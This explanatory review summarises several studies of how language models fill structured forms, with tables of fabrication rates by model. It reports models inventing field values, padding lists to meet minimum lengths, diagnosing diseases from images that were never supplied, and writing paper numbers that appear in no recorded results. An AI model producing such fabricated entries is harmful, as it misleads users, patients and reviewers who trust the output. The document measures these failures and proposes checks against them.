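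A single accuracy figure can hide fabricated entries. Suppose the input contains evidence for 950 of 1,000 fields. A system that fills those correctly and invents the other 50 is 95 percent accurate, although it fabricates an entry every time evidence is missing. The fabrication rate alone is also insufficient, because a system can bring it to zero by leaving every field blank. A test therefore has to report both how often the system fills fields that lack evidence and how often it leaves fields blank when the evidence is there.

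Ferguson and colleagues' scoring program can separate these errors because it distinguishes fields the model explicitly marked as empty from fields the model omitted. Their main results, however, combine all errors into one pass rate.

Some tests can't measure fabrication. For most forms in *FormFactory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated the correct values first and then had a language model write a text containing them. These texts contain the evidence by design, so a model is not penalized for always entering a value.

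### PhantomFill

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) does the reverse, using inputs written to contain no evidence for the fields. Forty were social media posts with counts of likes and replies but not the text of the replies. Another 20 were support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. Any specific claim about what people replied or what the customer said is therefore fabricated.

Thirteen models received the same inputs and questions in three formats:

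1. In prose, the model answers in two to four sentences.
2. In a form with escape values, every field accepts "insufficient evidence" or an explicit empty value.
3. In a form with required fields, the model has to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, list a minimum number of themes or complaints, and supply a representative quote or reaction.

A program scored the forms by checking whether the fields contained anything other than an escape value. Only the prose answers needed a judge model, which agreed with a second judge 93 percent of the time. Usman defines two rates for the forms:

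coerced fabrication rate = responses with invented entries ÷ all responses, with required fields

escape utilization rate = 1 − (responses with invented entries ÷ all responses), with escape values

A model that ignores the form and refuses in prose scores well on both rates because its response contains no invented entries. The second rate therefore does not strictly measure how often a model uses the escape value.

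These are the shares of responses with fabricated content on the social media posts:

| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open-weight models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

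The effect of the format was clearest in GPT-5.5, which fabricated a reaction to only 1 of 40 posts when answering in prose but to all 40 when it had to fill in required fields. Its prose answers show that it could recognize the lack of evidence. In tests of honesty under pressure, a model's answers can likewise differ from those it gives when asked neutrally.

Usman's conclusion that the form itself causes hallucination fits GPT-5.5 much better than the other models. Sonnet and most of the open-weight models fabricated nearly as often in prose as in the form, so the form accounts for little of their fabrication, and escape values helped them little for the same reason.

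Haiku has 0 percent in the last column, but it refused in prose all 40 times, and Opus did so in 39 of 53 responses. Software that expects JSON can't parse such a refusal and may treat it as a crash. Only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both fabrication and broken forms entirely.

Six models received the required-field form with an instruction not to infer sentiment. The instruction made no difference to four of them, including GPT-5.5, but it reduced the fabrication rate of Phi-4, a 14B open-weight model, from 100 percent to zero. Each model answered only ten times in this test.

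### When the model cannot break the format

Developers can prevent a model from refusing in prose by using constrained decoding, in which a program blocks every next word that would make the output invalid. Usman tried this with five open-weight models of 3B to 14B parameters. The models fabricated in 98 to 100 percent of responses when the form had no escape values, and in every response when the form had them.

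In the 200 forms with escape values, the models used one 12 times for the level of controversy and never for sentiment, themes or the representative reaction. Usman argues that the models detected the option but avoided it wherever using it would have meant not giving an answer. Alternatively, they may have detected the option but failed to detect that evidence was missing, since the same five models fabricated in 82 to 100 percent of their prose answers.

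Enforcing a format can also make extraction less reliable. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their test with the providers' tools for enforcing schemas, the share of valid outputs fell from 51 to 37 percent, partly because the tools rejected some complicated schemas, including the one for résumés. GPT-5 also extracted fewer correct values from credit agreements, where its pass rate fell from 86.9 to 70.0 percent.

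### Which fields attract fabrication

On the support tickets, GPT-5.5 again fabricated in none of its prose answers, none of the forms with escape values and all of the forms with required fields. The fields differed greatly:

| Required field | Type of entry | Invented by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sentiment | One option from a fixed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
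| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

In the quote field, the model wrote that no quote was available. It couldn't write such a disclaimer in a field limited to a fixed list without an escape value. Usman treats lists with a minimum length as similarly dangerous, but a list of complaints is free text and can also contain a disclaimer, which may be why the model invented so few.

The three Claude models fabricated nothing on the tickets. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time. Opus returned valid JSON with its own fields, which gave a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Developers would still have to adapt their software to accept this, but the software could parse the explanation.

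Sonnet invented a crowd's reactions in 90 percent of its responses but never invented a customer's, so a rate measured on one kind of form is a poor guide to the rate on another. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every required field correctly, so the refusals were due to the missing evidence and not a general reluctance to fill in forms.

PhantomFill has one author, covers two kinds of input in English and uses made-up examples. Most of its results rest on 20 or 40 responses. Forty fabrications in 40 attempts are consistent with a true rate as low as 91 percent, but even at that rate, GPT-5.5 would fabricate far more often in forms than in prose. The difference between Opus's 9 and 13 percent could easily be due to chance. The commercial models also ran through their developers' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions, and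 OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

### Lists that must have a minimum length

A document may contain only some of what a form asks for. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested this case on 558 real documents, such as emails, receipts and job advertisements, after establishing how many items each contained.

In one example, an email asked only for an estimate of how much time the recipient would spend on certain matters, but the schema required at least three requests. Qwen3.5-9B returned the actual request, a sentence that asked for nothing, and "Thanks, Alan".

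The table shows how often eight open-weight models listed too many items when the document contained fewer than the minimum of three or five:

| Instructions about length | Lists with too many items |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| Minimum shown in the schema | 55.4% |
| Minimum enforced by constrained decoding | 90.1% |
| Minimum enforced, but "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

The third figure mostly results from the enforcement, which makes a short list almost impossible. The last figure is more informative because the models could have filled the remaining places with "N/A", and about half the lists still contained too many items.

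Barali and Paudel count the extra items as errors, even though the models arguably followed instructions, since the schema asked for at least three items. They do so because developers write a schema before seeing the document, and because users can't tell from a padded list that anything is missing. Their controls also suggest that the models were adding items to reach the minimum, not searching more thoroughly, because a minimum did not lengthen the lists when a document already contained enough items.

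Even requiring a list to have at least one item can cause fabrication. When a document contained no items of the requested kind, the models listed at least one in 34.9 percent of cases without a minimum and in 82.4 percent with an enforced minimum of one. Of 9,542 real schemas, 7.7 percent required at least one item in some list of text entries or records.

Adding a line that allowed shorter lists reduced the share of padded lists to slightly below the share when no minimum was set. But the models then missed 24.3 percent of the real items instead of 17.0 percent.

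When a model's list is too short, many programs automatically send it back to the model with the error message. One such retry made things worse, raising the share of these lists with too many items from 10 to 69 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14 to 78 percent for Kimi K3. Longer reasoning didn't help Qwen3.5-9B either. In nearly nine in ten cases where it padded the list, it had mentioned the shortage in its reasoning.

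Barali and Paudel chose documents to cover each number of items evenly, so the figures don't show how often this problem occurs in practice. They tested no closed commercial models.

### Questions about missing images and files

Sometimes the whole input is missing, for example because an upload failed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions in 20 categories and counted how often models described the missing images without expressing doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did so more than 60 percent of the time on average. With extra instructions that are common in evaluations, most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

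The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any images, repeating the request 200 times for each kind. It often reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but overall it named a disease more often. Its diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment. A patient whose skin photo failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

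A university news article, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), reports a much lower rate. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented diagnoses in 18 percent of cases with missing images, relying on assumptions about the patient's demographic group. The rate depends on the questions and prompts, so neither study gives a general figure.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that one cause is that training data pair questions with matching images, so a model never learns what to do when the image is absent. If the answer is fairly predictable from the question alone, a model that ignores the image does almost as well in training as one that uses it. The tendency to report disease may come from the same data, because people are more likely to publish images that show something noteworthy.

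A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model used the image. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy. The researchers also trained a small text-only model that outperformed radiologists by more than 10 percent on a test about chest X-rays. As with documents, a tester can remove the image and see whether the answer changes. A program can also check that an attachment has arrived before sending the question to the model.

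Some developers test for invented inputs before releasing a model. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic uses 500 prompts that require tools the model doesn't have and 500 that refer to missing attachments or contain unfilled placeholders. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely to hallucinate inputs than its previous models.

A missing file is harder to handle when the user claims to know what it contains. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), AI agents had to decide whether to act while a necessary record was unavailable. In one version, the requester said someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. This claim affected the agents' decisions more than the absence of the record did. A form should therefore record what a document shows separately from what a user reports.

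### Checking each entry against a passage

These results suggest a procedure for checking forms:

1. The schema gives every field an escape value, and fixed lists include it among their options.
2. For each entry, the model quotes the passage of the input that supports it.
3. A program searches the input for the quoted passage.
4. A verifier decides whether the passage supports this value for this field.
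5. For each empty field, a second search looks for evidence that the model missed.

On the support ticket, the model might enter "frustrated" and quote "priority: high". The program would find that quote in the ticket, so the entry would pass the third step. It should fail the fourth, because a high priority does not show how the customer felt.

Searching for the passage catches invented quotations but misses real text placed in the wrong field. In Barali and Paudel's test, 46.6 percent of the extra items would have passed such a search when the schema showed a minimum. The verifier in the fourth step can make all the same mistakes as programs that check citations.

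A form may also need more than one escape value. A doctor needs to respond differently to "no allergies" and "the patient was not asked about allergies", but both can end up as a blank field.

*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes another way to find suspicious entries, using two requests per document. In the first, the model looks for a value for each field in turn. In the second, it scans the document freely and lists the values that stand out. If only the first request produces a value for a field, the system lowers that value's confidence score, because the model may have produced it only because it was asked to fill the field. A real but inconspicuous value would also get a lower score, so a low score is a reason to check the entry rather than delete it.

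Before using such a system, developers should test whether it leaves fields empty when the input lacks the evidence and still fills them when the input contains it.

### A form-filling system for medical calls

Hippocratic AI, a company whose AI agents phone patients, uses several of these checks. In *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), the company describes a system that turns each call into a structured record. Each field contains either a value of the right type or the symbol ⊥, which marks it as unfilled.

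During the call, the system identifies which question the patient is answering and proposes a value based on the last few exchanges. After the call, it goes through the whole transcript again and collects possible answers for each field, with the evidence for them. This second pass can recover an answer the patient gave before the agent asked the question, and reveal contradictory answers. Finally, the system compares the two sets of answers and either chooses a value or marks the field as unresolved.

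For names, phone numbers, medications and other important details, the agent repeats the value to the patient and records it only if the patient confirms it. Unlike a model working from a finished document, the agent can ask for missing evidence.

Human reviewers checked every field for a random 2.5 percent of calls. In two periods in late 2025, they corrected 0.117 and 0.17 percent of the fields. The share of calls with at least one error was 0.58 percent in one period and 0.44 percent in the other. Problems such as misheard speech and faulty configuration accounted for 60 percent of the calls with errors. Mukherjee and colleagues report an error rate of 15.0 percent for their main model alone and 0.5 percent for the complete system, which suggests that the added checks prevent most errors.

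The company measured these rates itself, and they don't separate invented entries from fields wrongly left empty. They also don't show what the system does when a patient never answers a question. If only one field in 1,000 lacked an answer, the system could invent an entry every time and still have an error rate of 0.1 percent. The results therefore can't be compared with those of PhantomFill, where the evidence was always missing.

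### Comparing reported numbers with recorded results

A table in a research paper, like a form, has blanks to fill, and a language model can fill them with plausible numbers even if the experiment failed. Reported numbers are easier to check than most claims when the experiment ran on a computer that recorded its results.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, built such a check into a system that plans experiments, runs them and writes papers about them:

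1. While the experiments run, the system stores every result in a registry, including averages, standard deviations and the results of individual runs.
2. It fills in the tables from the registry before the model writes the text. The model can read the registry but can't change it.
3. A program extracts every number from the finished text and looks for it among the results for the same experimental condition.
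4. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match, the system rejects the paper. In other sections, it replaces the number with a visible placeholder.

Matching numbers by condition matters because a paper can attribute a real result to the wrong condition. If method A had an accuracy of 0.84 and method B had an accuracy of 0.79, a paper that gives 0.79 for method A should fail the check, even though 0.79 is in the registry.

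The researchers ran the system on ten topics with and without verification, and counted a paper as accepted if its quality score was at least 5 out of 10. Three papers were accepted with verification and five without it, but three of those five contained values that appeared in no record. The sample is small and the developers audited the papers themselves, but the result shows how an evaluation that ignores the records can reward fabrication.

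The system can also stop instead of writing. In another experiment, 13 of 70 runs produced no valid paper. Eleven of these stopped at the drafting stage, which requires usable results to continue.

But a number can match the registry and still be meaningless. One paper compared eight methods of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will perform on new data. The experiment recorded a bias of exactly zero for all eight, so the paper could not show which was best. A separate check flagged the identical results, but the run continued, and the paper passed the number check because the experiment had actually recorded the zeros. In another run, the system received scripted guidance, in place of a human expert's, to make sure that the methods produced different results, and the resulting paper had a usable comparison.

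Numbers calculated from several results need another check, as Liu and colleagues' own paper shows. It gives the system an overall score of 0.867 on 20 scientific tasks. The scores by field are 0.912 for seven biology tasks, 0.898 for three statistics tasks and 0.489 for ten physics tasks. The average across all 20 tasks is therefore about 0.70. The published score matches an average of ten runs, with seven from biology, two from statistics and one from physics. The same weights reproduce the overall scores of the two competing systems. To catch this discrepancy, a verifier would have to recalculate the average and check which runs went into it, as well as look up the individual results.
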